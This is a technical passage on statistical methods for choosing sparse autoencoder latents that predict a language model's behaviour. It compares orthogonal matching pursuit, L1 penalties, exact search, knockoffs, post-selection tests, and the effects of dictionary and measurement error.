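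All these rules score each feature separately, so they tend to keep noisy copies. They can also need far more data than OMP. Suppose Y = x1 + 0.1·x2 plus noise with standard deviation 0.1, and the features are independent. When a rule scores x2, x1 acts as noise, so x2 stands out from 16,384 candidates only with more than about 4,000 inputs, by the rough calculation used earlier with a threshold of 6.2. Once OMP has removed x1, about 80 inputs are enough.

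### Fitting features together

The L1-penalised rule fits all the candidates at once by minimising

(1/n) Σ_i log(1 + exp(−y_i(β₀ + x_iᵀβ))) + λ‖β‖₁

with labels y_i of 1 or −1, and keeps the k features with the largest |β_j|. A noisy copy usually gets a small coefficient because it adds little to the original. The model treats the log-odds of the label as a weighted sum of the features. Here too the features need similar scales, since a feature with small values requires a large coefficient, which the penalty discourages. Wainwright's recovery theorem for the Lasso covers linear regression with independent noise, not this logistic version.

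Adaptive thresholding starts with many neurons and removes them in rounds, whereas OMP adds features one at a time. The researcher trains a probe on all the starting neurons, keeps those with the largest coefficients, retrains on them and repeats until k are left. Gurnee and colleagues used a mixture of L1 and squared penalties in each round. A dropped neuron cannot return, just as OMP cannot remove a feature it has picked, so the method depends on the accuracy of the early fits, which have many coefficients to estimate. In the earlier example where x3 ≈ 0.7·x1 + 0.7·x2, OMP always picks x3 first. Given enough data and a light penalty, adaptive thresholding would discard x3 in its first round, because the full fit gives x1, x2 and x3 coefficients close to 1, 1 and 0.

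Exact k-sparse search looks for the best set of k features. Gurnee and colleagues call their version optimal sparse probing. It minimises the loss of a support vector machine, a type of linear classifier, plus a squared penalty, with at most k non-zero coefficients. The solver keeps a lower bound on the best achievable loss. If the current set's loss reaches that bound, this proves that no other allowed set has a lower loss.

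This proof concerns only the fit to the sample, within the pool of neurons the solver searched. Gurnee and colleagues first cut each layer to the 50 neurons with the largest mean difference, which still leaves 537 million sets of eight. They also stopped the search after 60 seconds. At larger k, the search often reached this limit without producing a proof. The squared penalty often had to be quite high for the solver to finish quickly, and the proof applies only to the objective with that penalty.

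Even a completed search can return the wrong features. Let Y = 0.2·x1 plus noise with standard deviation 1, and let x3 be a noisy copy of x1 that has a correlation of 0.9 with it. With 100 inputs and k = 1, a least-squares search picks x3 about a third of the time, because x3 happens to fit those inputs better. With 10,000 inputs, it almost never picks x3.

Exact search does not need the irrepresentable condition. In the example where OMP always picks x3, with noise of standard deviation 0.5, an exact search over the three features nearly always returns {x1, x2} given about 300 inputs. The pre-filter can undo this advantage. Fan and Lv's simulation included an influential variable that was uncorrelated with Y on its own, and a filter based on mean differences would probably discard such a variable before the search began.

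The table compares the rules with OMP. The fourth column assumes independent features, and β_min is the smallest influential coefficient.

| Rule | Noisy copy of an influential feature | False selections | Inputs needed | Proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, correlation, mutual information | Usually keeps it | No control, since the rule always returns k features | For correlation, about τ²·Var(Y)/β_min² | For correlation, a long enough list contains every influential feature as n grows, if each correlates with Y on its own (Fan and Lv) |
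| L1 penalty | Usually drops it | Depends on the penalty | About 2k log(p − k) + k + 1 | Exact recovery in the limit, for linear regression (Wainwright) |
| Adaptive thresholding | Drops it if the early fits are accurate | No control | Enough for an accurate first fit | None for the version used in probing |
| Exact search | Drops it, given enough data | No control | k + 1 for least squares without noise | Best fit to the sample within the pool searched |
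| OMP | Drops it if the irrepresentable condition holds | None, except with a stated probability | About 2k log(p − k) when noise is small | Recovery at finite n, for Gaussian features (Joseph) |

### How well the selected features predict

Gurnee and colleagues measured each rule by its F1 score on held-out text. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted positives that are correct) and recall (the share of true positives that the probe finds). The scores are averages over models and properties, using the best layer for each. Exact search started from the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences, and the other rules started from the top 1,024.

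| Rule | F1 with one neuron | F1 with eight neurons | Runtime in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| L1 penalty | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53 |

The simplest rule does almost as well as exact search in a fraction of the time. Gurnee and colleagues recommend mean differences when speed matters, adaptive thresholding for a wide range of k, and exact search when the researcher needs a formal guarantee. Prediction scores are a weak test of whether a rule found the right neurons, because a noisy copy of a relevant neuron can predict the label nearly as well as the neuron itself. For the same reason, similar F1 scores do not show that the rules picked the same neurons.

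The choice of negative examples matters as much as the choice of selection rule, because no rule can separate two features that the dataset does not separate. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of probing for names of politicians. If all the negative examples are names of other people, a neuron that responds to any political content can score as well as one for politicians. If the negative examples are random tokens, so can a neuron that responds to any person's name.

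In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes work better on SAE latents than on the activations they come from. They collected 113 binary classification datasets and ran Gemma 2 9B on each prompt, keeping the activation at the last token. For the SAE probes, they selected 16 or 128 latents by mean difference and fitted an L1-penalised logistic regression. The baselines were logistic regression and four other methods trained on the activation itself.

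To imitate how a practitioner would choose a method, they picked the best one for each dataset on validation data and measured it on test data, once with the SAE probes among the options and once without. With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them also did not improve the average score when training data were scarce or one class was rare. With mislabelled training examples, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression and again found no benefit.

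On eight datasets where the test prompts differed in kind from the training prompts, the SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression. In one task, the probe was trained to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences and tested on sentences in another language. The eight latents with the largest mean differences included one for mentions of living rooms and another that an automatic description linked to "objects and materials related to scientific experiments". A language model ranked the eight by relevance, and keeping only the top one raised the AUC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, by 0.024 on the test sentences. Ranking by mean difference had selected latents that were associated with the label only in the training data.

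Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that results like these provide little evidence about using SAEs for discovery, because the 113 tasks start from a known concept, while a researcher investigating a behaviour wants to find out which concepts predict it. They also point out that an SAE's output contains less information than the original activation, which gives a probe on the activation an advantage. Selecting features for a behaviour is a discovery task, so the negative results don't rule out latents as candidates. However, the benchmarks also don't show that a selection rule finds the right ones.

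### Later benchmarks and a test of OMP

Most later benchmarks also score latents one at a time. *AbsTopK* (2025) ranks them by mean difference on 35 tasks with 4,000 training examples each. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) runs the 113 tasks with one or five features. It first divides each feature by its average non-zero activation, which would put latent B ahead of latent A in the earlier example. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mutual information to select 1, 20 or 100 latents for four text-classification datasets. None of the three papers selects latents with OMP.

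*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* also repeats the selection inside each fold of its cross-validation. This avoids the inflated scores that result from selecting on all the data and then cross-validating. In a sample of 100 inputs, the most correlated of 16,384 latents unrelated to the label typically has a correlation of about 0.4 with it by chance. If the researcher chose that latent using all 100 inputs, the chance correlation is present in every fold.

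These benchmarks compare SAEs while holding the selection rule fixed. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested how well such scores track SAE quality. On 35 SAEs trained on synthetic activations with known features, probe accuracy generally rose with the match between the SAE's decoder directions and the true ones. But when the probe used 16 latents, almost every SAE reached over 99 per cent accuracy at detecting features it should have learned, while its average match with the true directions was only between 0.56 and 0.79 (1 is perfect).

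In another test, Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that each latent had another latent's direction. Accuracy on the 113-task benchmark stayed at 88.1 per cent, because a probe uses only activation values. An SAE with random encoder weights still reached 74.5 per cent. Probes can therefore reach high accuracy even when the latents' directions are wrong, and those directions determine what happens when a researcher intervenes on a latent.

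Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested a form of OMP on image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They used SAEs with 128 to 4,096 latents and looked for latents that match human labels of objects in photographs and attributes of birds. Their version of OMP allows only non-negative coefficients and selects one or three latents for each label.

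They compared it with their own method, Fully-Binary Matching Pursuit, which records only whether each latent fires. The method picks the latent that best matches the label, removes the positive examples this latent covers, and then picks the latent that best matches the remaining examples. It stops when adding another latent would not raise F1.

On the object labels, OMP with three latents was competitive for small and medium SAEs. On the bird attributes, its score was close to that of an untrained SAE. Klotz and colleagues then used pairs of images that differ in one labelled attribute and checked whether the matched latents changed in the expected direction. On this test, the binary method beat OMP at nearly every SAE size. They attribute the difference to OMP fitting the size of an activation to a label that is only 0 or 1. This may matter less when Y is a continuous quantity such as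 a logit difference.

The study also compared the binary method with ranking latents by their individual F1 scores and taking the top k. For one type of SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 10, the binary method scored 0.40 above an untrained SAE and the ranking scored 0.16 above it. The binary method probably benefited from looking at what earlier picks left unexplained, but it also had the advantage of being able to stop early, while the ranking had to use all ten latents.

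### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

Most of the rules above return k features even if none of them matters. Knockoffs, the artificial columns introduced earlier, let the number of selected features depend on the data and limit the expected share of false selections.

The researcher builds a knockoff X̃_j for each feature X_j. The knockoffs must satisfy two conditions:

- Swapping any group of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of all 2p columns unchanged.
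- Given the real features, the knockoffs are independent of Y.

The next step is to fit one model to all 2p columns and compute

W_j = |β_j| − |β̃_j|

where β̃_j is the knockoff's coefficient. A feature counts as irrelevant if it is independent of Y given all the other features in the pool. An irrelevant feature and its knockoff are interchangeable, so when W_j isn't zero it is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of features with W_j ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W_j ≥ t. For a target rate q, the method selects every feature with W_j at or above the smallest t for which

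(1 + #{j : W_j ≤ −t}) / max(1, #{j : W_j ≥ t}) ≤ q

This keeps the false discovery rate at or below q for any sample size, if the knockoffs satisfy both conditions exactly.

A noisy copy of a latent counts as irrelevant under this definition, because it adds no information about Y once the original is known. This is stricter than testing each latent's correlation with Y and adjusting the p-values, where a noisy copy is a correct discovery. However, if two latents are exact duplicates, each is independent of Y given the other, so both count as irrelevant even if the behaviour depends on them.

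OMP can supply the scores if the researcher runs it on all 2p columns and gives high scores to features that enter early. The false discovery guarantee then holds without the irrepresentable condition. In the example where x3 closely matches x1 + x2, OMP would pick the knockoff of x3 about as often as x3. The drawback is lower power, because the knockoffs of strongly correlated features have to be close copies of the originals. In this example, the standard construction gives each knockoff a correlation of at least 0.98 with its original, so telling them apart takes a lot of data.

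The inequality also sets a minimum number of selected features. At q = 0.1, the method must select at least ten features if it selects any, even when no W_j is negative. If a behaviour depends on five features, the method must either select nothing or include at least five false ones.

### The Enkhbayar study

In the study of film-review sentences described earlier, Enkhbayar scored the 512 most active latents using an L1-penalised logistic regression on the latents and their knockoffs. At a target rate of 0.1, the score threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed it.

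The filter that cut the pool from 32,768 latents to 512 doesn't use the labels, so it doesn't favour latents that match them by chance. But it does change what counts as a true discovery. If a discarded latent carries the relevant information, a noisy copy among the 512 counts as a true discovery because the original is no longer in the pool. The filter also favours latents that fire often, and seven of the ten highest-scoring latents are active on more than half of the sentences.

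The paper describes its guarantee as free of normality assumptions, and the theorem does allow any distribution, but the researcher has to know that distribution. Using a Gaussian model instead, as Enkhbayar did, can cause systematic errors. Suppose latent c fires exactly when latents a and b fire together, and the label depends on whether both fire. Given a and b, c adds no information about the label, so it counts as irrelevant. A linear model will still give c a large coefficient, because no weighted sum of a and b reproduces their joint firing. A Gaussian knockoff of c matches only means and correlations, so it misses the joint firing and gets a smaller coefficient. W_c is then positive in nearly every sample, and the method wrongly selects c.

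Even with exact knockoffs, the guarantee would only limit the average share of false discoveries over repeated samples to 10 per cent. A particular list can contain a larger share, so the guarantee would not support the paper's suggested wording, that at most 10 per cent of the 129 discoveries are false.

Enkhbayar also concludes that about 75 per cent of the 512 latents carry no relevant signal, because the method did not select them. But a relevant latent can miss the threshold if its effect is weak or if it overlaps with another latent, and the paper's figures suggest that some did. Of the 512 statistics, 332 are positive, so at most 180 are negative. Irrelevant latents should be positive about as often as negative, so at most about 180 of the positive ones are irrelevant and roughly 150 or more are relevant. If about 10 per cent of the selected latents are false, about 116 of them are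 relevant, and the method missed at least 35 or so others. This estimate again depends on the knockoffs being exact.

Negative statistics are expected by chance, and the method uses them to estimate the number of false discoveries. Enkhbayar instead treats the latents with the most negative statistics, down to −0.445, as features that mislead. With 129 latents selected at a false discovery rate of 0.1, at most 11 can have a statistic of −0.158 or lower, and the results don't show that these differ from other irrelevant latents.

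The other supporting figures are weak. The average statistic of the selected latents is 5.4 times the average absolute statistic of the rest, which the paper presents as a signal-to-noise ratio. But the method selects latents for their large statistics, so some gap would appear even without any signal. Selecting the top quarter of pure normal noise gives a ratio of about 2. The classifier's 77.4 per cent accuracy was measured on its training data. All the results come from one random seed, and new knockoffs could produce a different list of latents.

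### Testing features after selection

A researcher who has run OMP may want a p-value for each selected feature, but the ordinary p-value from a regression on the selected features is too small because it ignores the search. In a pool of 16,384 irrelevant and independent features, the best one typically has a z-score of about 4.1, or an ordinary p-value of 0.00004. *A significance test for forward stepwise model selection* (2014) gives an example in which ordinary p-values stay small even after forward stepwise regression has found the real variables and begun to add noise variables, while corrected p-values do not.

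*Exact Post-Selection Inference for Sequential Regression Procedures* (Tibshirani, Taylor and colleagues, 2014) derives exact p-values, corrected for selection, for forward stepwise regression, a close relative of OMP that adds whichever variable most reduces the squared error. Each pick amounts to a set of linear inequalities on the response Y. For example, if OMP with standardised columns picks feature j first, then |X_jᵀY| is at least as large as |X_lᵀY| for every other feature l, and these inequalities are linear in Y once the sign of X_jᵀY is fixed. The residual after each refit is also linear in Y, so later picks add more inequalities of the same kind. Among all values of Y that would lead to the same picks, an estimated coefficient follows a truncated normal distribution, which gives the p-value. The same reasoning should apply to OMP when the number of steps is fixed in advance.

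The method assumes that Y is Gaussian around its mean for a fixed table X. Logits have no random error of this kind, so the assumption has no obvious justification for them. Also, the p-value tests whether a feature has a non-zero coefficient in a regression on the selected features, not whether it belongs to the influential set. In the example where OMP picks x3 first, x3 would easily pass the test with enough data, because it predicts Y very well when x1 and x2 are not in the fit.

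Stability selection, which Nicolai Meinshausen and Peter Bühlmann introduced in 2010, reruns the selection on many random halves of the data. It keeps the features that appear in more than a share π of the runs, where π is above one half. If each run selects q features on average, the expected number of false selections is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With p = 16,384, q = 50 and π = 0.9, the bound is 0.19. It assumes that the method is no worse than random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. A noisy copy breaks the second assumption because it is far more likely to be selected than an unrelated latent. In the x3 example, OMP picks x3 in nearly every half-sample, so stability selection keeps the wrong feature. Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. If OMP picks each of two copies in half of the runs, neither reaches the threshold.

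Held-out testing needs fewer assumptions. The researcher selects features on one part of the data and tests them on the rest, where an ordinary test is valid because those inputs played no part in the selection. The correction for multiple tests also covers only the selected features. With 1,000 test inputs and an overall error rate of 1 per cent, each of ten selected latents needs a correlation of about 0.10 with Y to pass, compared with 0.16 if all 16,384 are tested. Related inputs, such as the same question in three templates, have to go into the same part of the split. A held-out correlation test cannot identify a noisy copy, because the copy also correlates with Y in new data.

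Testing against known alternatives can remove some of these features. Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026), in *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, did this for a model that reconstructs neutrino directions from detector signals. They split a million events into separate sets for training the SAE, checking its reconstruction, finding candidate latents, validating them and testing interventions. They fixed the thresholds before the final evaluation. A candidate had to separate two classes of events in the validation set, both before and after they matched the classes on five other variables, including total charge and number of pulses.

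Several latents that varied with a particle's direction failed the matched test. The strongest validated latent, which fires on bright events with little noise, had an AUC of 0.91 before matching and 0.79 after. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues then trained the SAE with four random seeds. A counterpart of this latent passed the same tests in three of the four SAEs, but a latent for noisy events passed in only one. Held-out data had confirmed the noisy-event latent as a predictor, but its presence in the candidate pool depended on the seed.

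## Errors in the features themselves

The theorems take the columns of X as given, but a researcher who wants to know which of the model's own variables matter has only an SAE's estimates of them. These estimates can be wrong because the SAE learned the wrong directions or because its encoder incorrectly identifies which directions are present in an activation. Either error is already in X before OMP selects any columns.

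### Reading features out of one activation

To fill one row of X, the SAE has to solve h ≈ Dz for one input, where the columns of D are the decoder directions, scaled to length 1. OMP can also solve this problem, with D as the design matrix, the coordinates of h as the rows and the set of active features as the influential set. In Gemma 2 2B, h has 2,304 coordinates, so a dictionary of 16,384 latents gives n = 2,304 and p = 16,384. Recovering the active set shows which features are present but does not show which ones later layers use.

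The answer also depends on what the dictionary contains. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) decomposes image embeddings into embeddings of named concepts. For a picture of a cat, the sparsest explanation would be the single concept "cat", so the paper uses the difference between each concept and its parent as a direction. The explanation then runs from "animal" through "mammal" to "cat". The paper also replaces standard OMP with a version that follows the hierarchy, because standard OMP can return concepts that don't belong on the same path.

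OMP finds every possible set of k active features if the coherence of D is below 1/(2k − 1). Coherence here means the largest overlap, or absolute cosine, between two decoder directions. It is a property of the dictionary, unlike the correlation of two latents across inputs. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *DB-KSVD*, give a lower limit on the coherence of m directions in d dimensions when m is larger than d:

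μ ≥ √((m − d) / (d(m − 1)))

For 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B, this minimum is 0.019. Even the best possible dictionary of that size therefore has a worst-case guarantee for at most 26 active features, but Valentin and colleagues train dictionaries with up to 80.

### One-step and iterative decoding

A standard SAE encoder reads each feature with one inner product and then applies a threshold. If it uses the decoder direction d_i for this, its estimate before the threshold is

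ẑ_i = d_iᵀh = z_i + Σ_{j≠i} z_j d_iᵀd_j

The sum is interference from the other active features. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, bounds it for directions drawn independently and uniformly at random. The active set is fixed before the draw, and no coefficient exceeds 1 in absolute value. Without noise, all m estimates are within ε of the true values with probability at least 1 − δ if

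d ≥ (2k/ε²) log(2m/δ)

The number of dimensions therefore has to grow like k log m. As in Joseph's theorem, the interference terms have random signs and partly cancel. Vompa contrasts this with a 2026 result by Nikhil Garg, Jon Kleinberg and Kenny Peng, which covers every active set at once but requires on the order of k² log m dimensions. They prove that no linear decoder can do much better.

The table applies these results to m = 16,384 directions in d = 2,304 dimensions. For random directions, the largest overlap between any two is about √(4 log m / d), or 0.13.

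| Dictionary | Guarantee | Active features covered |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest possible overlap, 0.019 | OMP, every active set | 26 |
| Random directions, overlap 0.13 | OMP, every active set | 4 |
| Random directions | One-step decoding, one fixed active set, error probability 0.01 (Vompa) | 19 |

The last row assumes that all active coefficients equal 1, so a threshold of one half separates active features from inactive ones. If the weakest active coefficient is a tenth of the strongest, ε has to fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the bound requires 100 times as many dimensions.

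Iterative methods can do better than linear ones because they remove the interference from features they have already found. L1 minimisation recovers every k-sparse code from order k log(m/k) suitably random dimensions. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a million features, 100 of them active. Ignoring constants, iterative recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000, while a typical language model has 4,096. OMP stopped after k steps doesn't share this uniform guarantee, because Mo and Shen's limit on the isometry constant brings the number of dimensions needed back to order k².

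Vompa's probability is taken over random draws of all the directions, but a trained SAE has one fixed dictionary. Some of the guarantee still carries over, because if the error probability is 0.01 for every fixed active set, at least 90 per cent of random dictionaries fail on at most 10 per cent of active sets.

This holds only if the sets of active features are unrelated to the features' directions, which is doubtful. *The Geometry of Concepts* found that latents with similar decoder directions tend to fire together, and Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of concepts that can share a direction. When such features are active together, their interference on a third feature in the same region tends to have the same sign, so it adds up instead of cancelling. Vompa acknowledges that directions in real models may not be uniformly random.

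### How much decoder directions overlap

Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, compare the overlap between SAE decoder directions with √(20 log m / d), a loose upper limit on the overlap that a good dictionary of m latents in d dimensions should need. They report that pre-trained decoders often exceed this limit. For 16,384 latents in Gemma 2 2B, the limit is 0.29, more than twice the largest overlap among random directions. For a dictionary at that limit, the worst-case guarantee for Orthogonal Matching Pursuit covers only two active features.

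Average overlap is a poor substitute for maximum overlap. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds that the mean absolute overlap between SAE directions falls as the embedding dimension grows. But one exact duplicate among 16,384 latents raises a latent's mean overlap by only 0.00006.

Valentin and colleagues instead plot each direction's largest overlap with any other direction. They learned dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a classical algorithm that alternates between decoding activations by matching pursuit and updating the directions. Many of the directions nearly coincided with another. Matryoshka training, which makes small groups of latents reconstruct the activation before larger groups are used, reduced the overlap in both these dictionaries and SAEs.

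Encoders can partly compensate for overlap between decoder directions. If the directions were orthogonal, the best encoder vector for a latent would equal its decoder direction. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of only 0.57 between the two for SAEs trained on text embeddings, and lower values for latents whose decoder direction is close to another's. Training has apparently made these encoder vectors less sensitive to neighbouring features, so the simple formula for ẑ_i may overstate the interference from those features.

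*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a result that matching pursuit can still identify the active features when directions overlap heavily, as long as the high overlap stays within small groups.

### SAEs that decode by matching pursuit

In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa and colleagues tested an SAE that uses matching pursuit as its encoder on 20 synthetic concepts in a two-level tree, with 11 parents and nine children. When siblings overlapped little, two standard SAEs merged child concepts with their parents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative overlaps that the true concepts did not have. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the overlaps between siblings when overlap was low or moderate. At high overlap it recovered both less well, and eventually it kept the levels apart but lost accuracy on the overlaps between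 siblings.

On vision models, Costa and colleagues added up each direction's largest overlaps with other directions. Over the whole dictionary, these totals were higher for the matching-pursuit SAE than for standard SAEs, but among latents active on the same input they were lower. The lower totals don't establish that the active latents are the right ones, because an inactive latent can still lie close to an active one.

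Matching pursuit also distorts feature values because it never refits earlier picks. Barin-Pacela and colleagues give the case h = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂, where the two directions have overlap ρ > 0 and z₁ is larger. Matching pursuit picks d₁ first and assigns it the value z₁ + ρz₂, then assigns d₂ the value (1 − ρ²)z₂. With z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, these values are 1.25 and 0.375. OMP picks the same two directions, but its refit returns 1 and 0.5.

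Even so, Vompa found that matching pursuit preserved a language model's behaviour better than one-step encoding. With 32 active latents on Qwen3-4B, replacing the activations with a one-step SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 0.100, compared with 0.041 for a matching-pursuit SAE. Vompa attributes the difference to a few very large coefficients in language-model activations, which a greedy method can remove first. A reconstruction that is better by this measure can still use the wrong features.

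### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested both sources of error on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. They used random directions to mix 50 to 10,000 features into fewer dimensions, usually with ten features active. The test data contained combinations of features absent from training. They scored each method by the average correlation between its recovered values and the true ones, after the best one-to-one matching.

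Barin-Pacela and colleagues solved the Lasso separately for each activation using the true dictionary, and scored at least 0.95 on familiar combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to identify the features. The SAEs mostly scored between 0.15 and 0.4. When the researchers kept each SAE's decoder but replaced its encoder with the same Lasso solver, the scores barely changed. Most of the error came from wrong feature directions in the decoders, which no decoding method can repair.

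A classical dictionary-learning method scored 0.75 to 0.95 in the same comparison, but only about 0.3 with 10,000 features. With 5,000 features, a TopK SAE activated about ten latents per input, which was the right number, but only 3 per cent of them matched a truly active feature. A design matrix built from such an SAE would bear little relation to the true features.

These runs used 5,000 training activations, whereas real SAEs often train on hundreds of millions. The paper tested larger training sets only with 100 features. In those tests, the classical method reached 0.98 with 1,000 activations, while TopK and ReLU SAEs stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000. However, a TopK SAE reached 0.87 on new combinations in another experiment with 100 features, so the size of the gap depends on the set-up.

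Nobody knows the true dictionary for real activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested probes on Gemma 2 2B across eight text datasets. Average accuracy was 95.8 per cent using feature values from classical dictionary learning, 94.6 per cent using those from a TopK SAE and 95.6 per cent using the raw activations. Probe accuracy is weak evidence of whether a method found the right directions, since Chanin could shuffle an SAE's decoder directions without changing probe accuracy.

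Valentin and colleagues found a smaller difference. Their dictionaries, learned from 2.6 million activations, were generally competitive with SAEs on six benchmark metrics. They infer that SAEs already find strong solutions. But both methods may miss the same features, and the benchmark can't rule this out because it has no true directions to compare with.

### What measurement error does to the regression

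Suppose a behaviour depends on one feature, Y = x1, and the SAE measures it with error:

x̂1 = x1 + u

Let x1 have variance 1, and let u be independent of it with variance s². Regressing Y on x̂1 gives a coefficient of 1/(1 + s²) instead of 1. With s² = 0.5, the coefficient is about 0.67.

Now add a feature x2 that has variance 1 and a correlation of r with x1. The SAE measures it exactly, and it has no effect on Y. With unlimited data, least squares on both columns gives

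coefficient of x̂1 = (1 − r²) / (1 + s² − r²)

coefficient of x2 = r s² / (1 + s² − r²)

For r = 0.5 and s² = 0.5, the coefficients are 0.6 and 0.2. The irrelevant feature gets a positive coefficient because it carries information about x1 that the error removed from x̂1.

OMP makes the same mistake. It first picks x̂1, which has a correlation of 0.82 with Y. The residual then has a correlation of 0.29 with x2. With the threshold of 6.2 for 16,384 features, OMP usually selects x2 once there are more than about 470 inputs. With the 39,400 inputs in the earlier example, the statistic for x2 is about 57, so OMP is almost certain to select it.

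This does not contradict Joseph's theorem. If all the variables are Gaussian, then

Y = 0.6·x̂1 + 0.2·x2 + ε

where ε is independent of both columns. The set {x̂1, x2} is the correct influential set for the measured features, even though x1 alone is the correct set for the true ones.

In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the true features and Σ_u that of independent errors, the coefficients of the measured features are

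(Σ + Σ_u)⁻¹ Σβ

This vector can have many non-zero entries even when β has only one. Suppose x1 has 100 neighbours, and every pair of these 101 features has a correlation of 0.1. If only x1 is measured with noise, with s² = 0.5, each neighbour gets a coefficient of about 0.003. These coefficients add up to a tail of 0.33, about eight times what Joseph's theorem allowed in the earlier example with 377,000 inputs.

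SAE errors can differ from independent noise. If a latent fires on only half the occurrences of a rare on-off feature, its correlation with the feature is about 0.71, the same as with an independent error of variance 1. Matching pursuit's errors contain other features. In the example with ρ = 0.5, suppose both features are active on every input, z₁ is always larger than z₂, and Y = z₁. Regressing Y on the recorded values then gives a coefficient of 1 for the first latent and −0.67 for the second, although the second feature has no effect on Y.

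A researcher who knew Σ_u could subtract it from the sample covariance matrix before solving for the coefficients. They could estimate Σ_u from the correlation between matched latents in two SAEs whose errors were independent. With s² = 0.5, that correlation would be 0.67. But two SAEs trained on the same model probably share some errors, such as absorption, which would raise the correlation and make the measurements look more accurate than they are.

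### Whether different SAEs find the same features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on activations from 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They matched latents one to one, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities exceeded 0.7. The table gives their results for Gemma 2 2B.

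| SAE type | Training tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |

With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction quality was generally very close to the reference, but most latents still failed the stricter test. A latent and its common partner can also seem to represent different things. In one pair with a moderate cosine, an automatic description linked one latent to medical words and its partner to mathematical expressions and code.

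Agreement between fully independent runs may be lower. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, both latents have the same index number, which suggests that the SAEs started from the same initial weights. They cite Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random seeds learn substantially different features. In the neutrino model described earlier, a validated latent had a counterpart in only one of four SAEs.

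A latent that appears under only one seed may still reflect structure that recurs across seeds. A 2026 study by Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues found that seed-dependent latents carry little predictive signal but cluster in low-dimensional subspaces that recur across seeds. Suppose one SAE has orthogonal directions a and b, and another has (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. If we ignore the rule that latents are non-negative, both reconstruct the same activations equally well. A behaviour that depends only on the amount of a has one influential latent in the first SAE and two in the second. OMP could return the correct set for each SAE, and the two sets would have no latent in common.

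A researcher can avoid the measurement problem by making the claim about the latents, whose values on each input are known exactly. The certificate then has to identify the SAE, because a different SAE may give a different list for the same behaviour. A claim about the model's own features needs further evidence that the selected directions, or at least the subspace they span, recur in an SAE retrained on new data from a new seed.

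## Whether the selected features cause the behaviour

OMP selects features by how well they predict the behaviour, so even a correct influential set only describes regression coefficients. A coefficient also measures a causal effect in the favourable case where the behaviour is a weighted sum of the features in the table, plus terms that don't depend on them. In that case, feature j's regression coefficient β_j is the amount the behaviour changes if a researcher raises that feature by one unit inside the model.

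Hidden common causes are less of a worry here than in medicine or economics, because everything a language model computes after a given layer depends only on that layer's activations. Confounding can therefore come only from the parts of those activations that the table leaves out. But the favourable case also requires the behaviour to be linear in the features, and language models are not linear.

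### An interaction that leaves no linear trace

Let x1 and x2 be independent features that each equal 1 or −1 with probability one half, and let

Y = x1·x2

The two features determine Y exactly, and flipping either one reverses Y's sign on every input. Yet each feature alone is independent of Y, because Y is equally likely to be 1 or −1 whichever value that feature takes. Every linear coefficient is therefore zero, and the influential set is empty.

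OMP then behaves as Joseph's theorem guarantees. Each column, including x1 and x2, is independent of Y, so the bound on chance correlations applies to all of them. With 16,384 independent features and a = 1, OMP returns the empty set with probability above 0.9998, regardless of the number of inputs.

Because SAE latents are never negative, an interaction between them usually gives each one a nonzero coefficient in a linear fit. Suppose x1 and x2 are independent on-off latents that each fire on 5 per cent of inputs, and Y is 1 when both fire and 0 otherwise. Switching one latent on raises Y by 1 on the 5 per cent of inputs where the other fires and has no effect on the rest, so its average effect is 0.05, which is also its least-squares coefficient. With 5,000 inputs, each latent's OMP statistic is about 15, so OMP finds both. But the linear fit explains only about 10 per cent of the variance,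 and the coefficients don't show that each latent affects Y only when the other fires.

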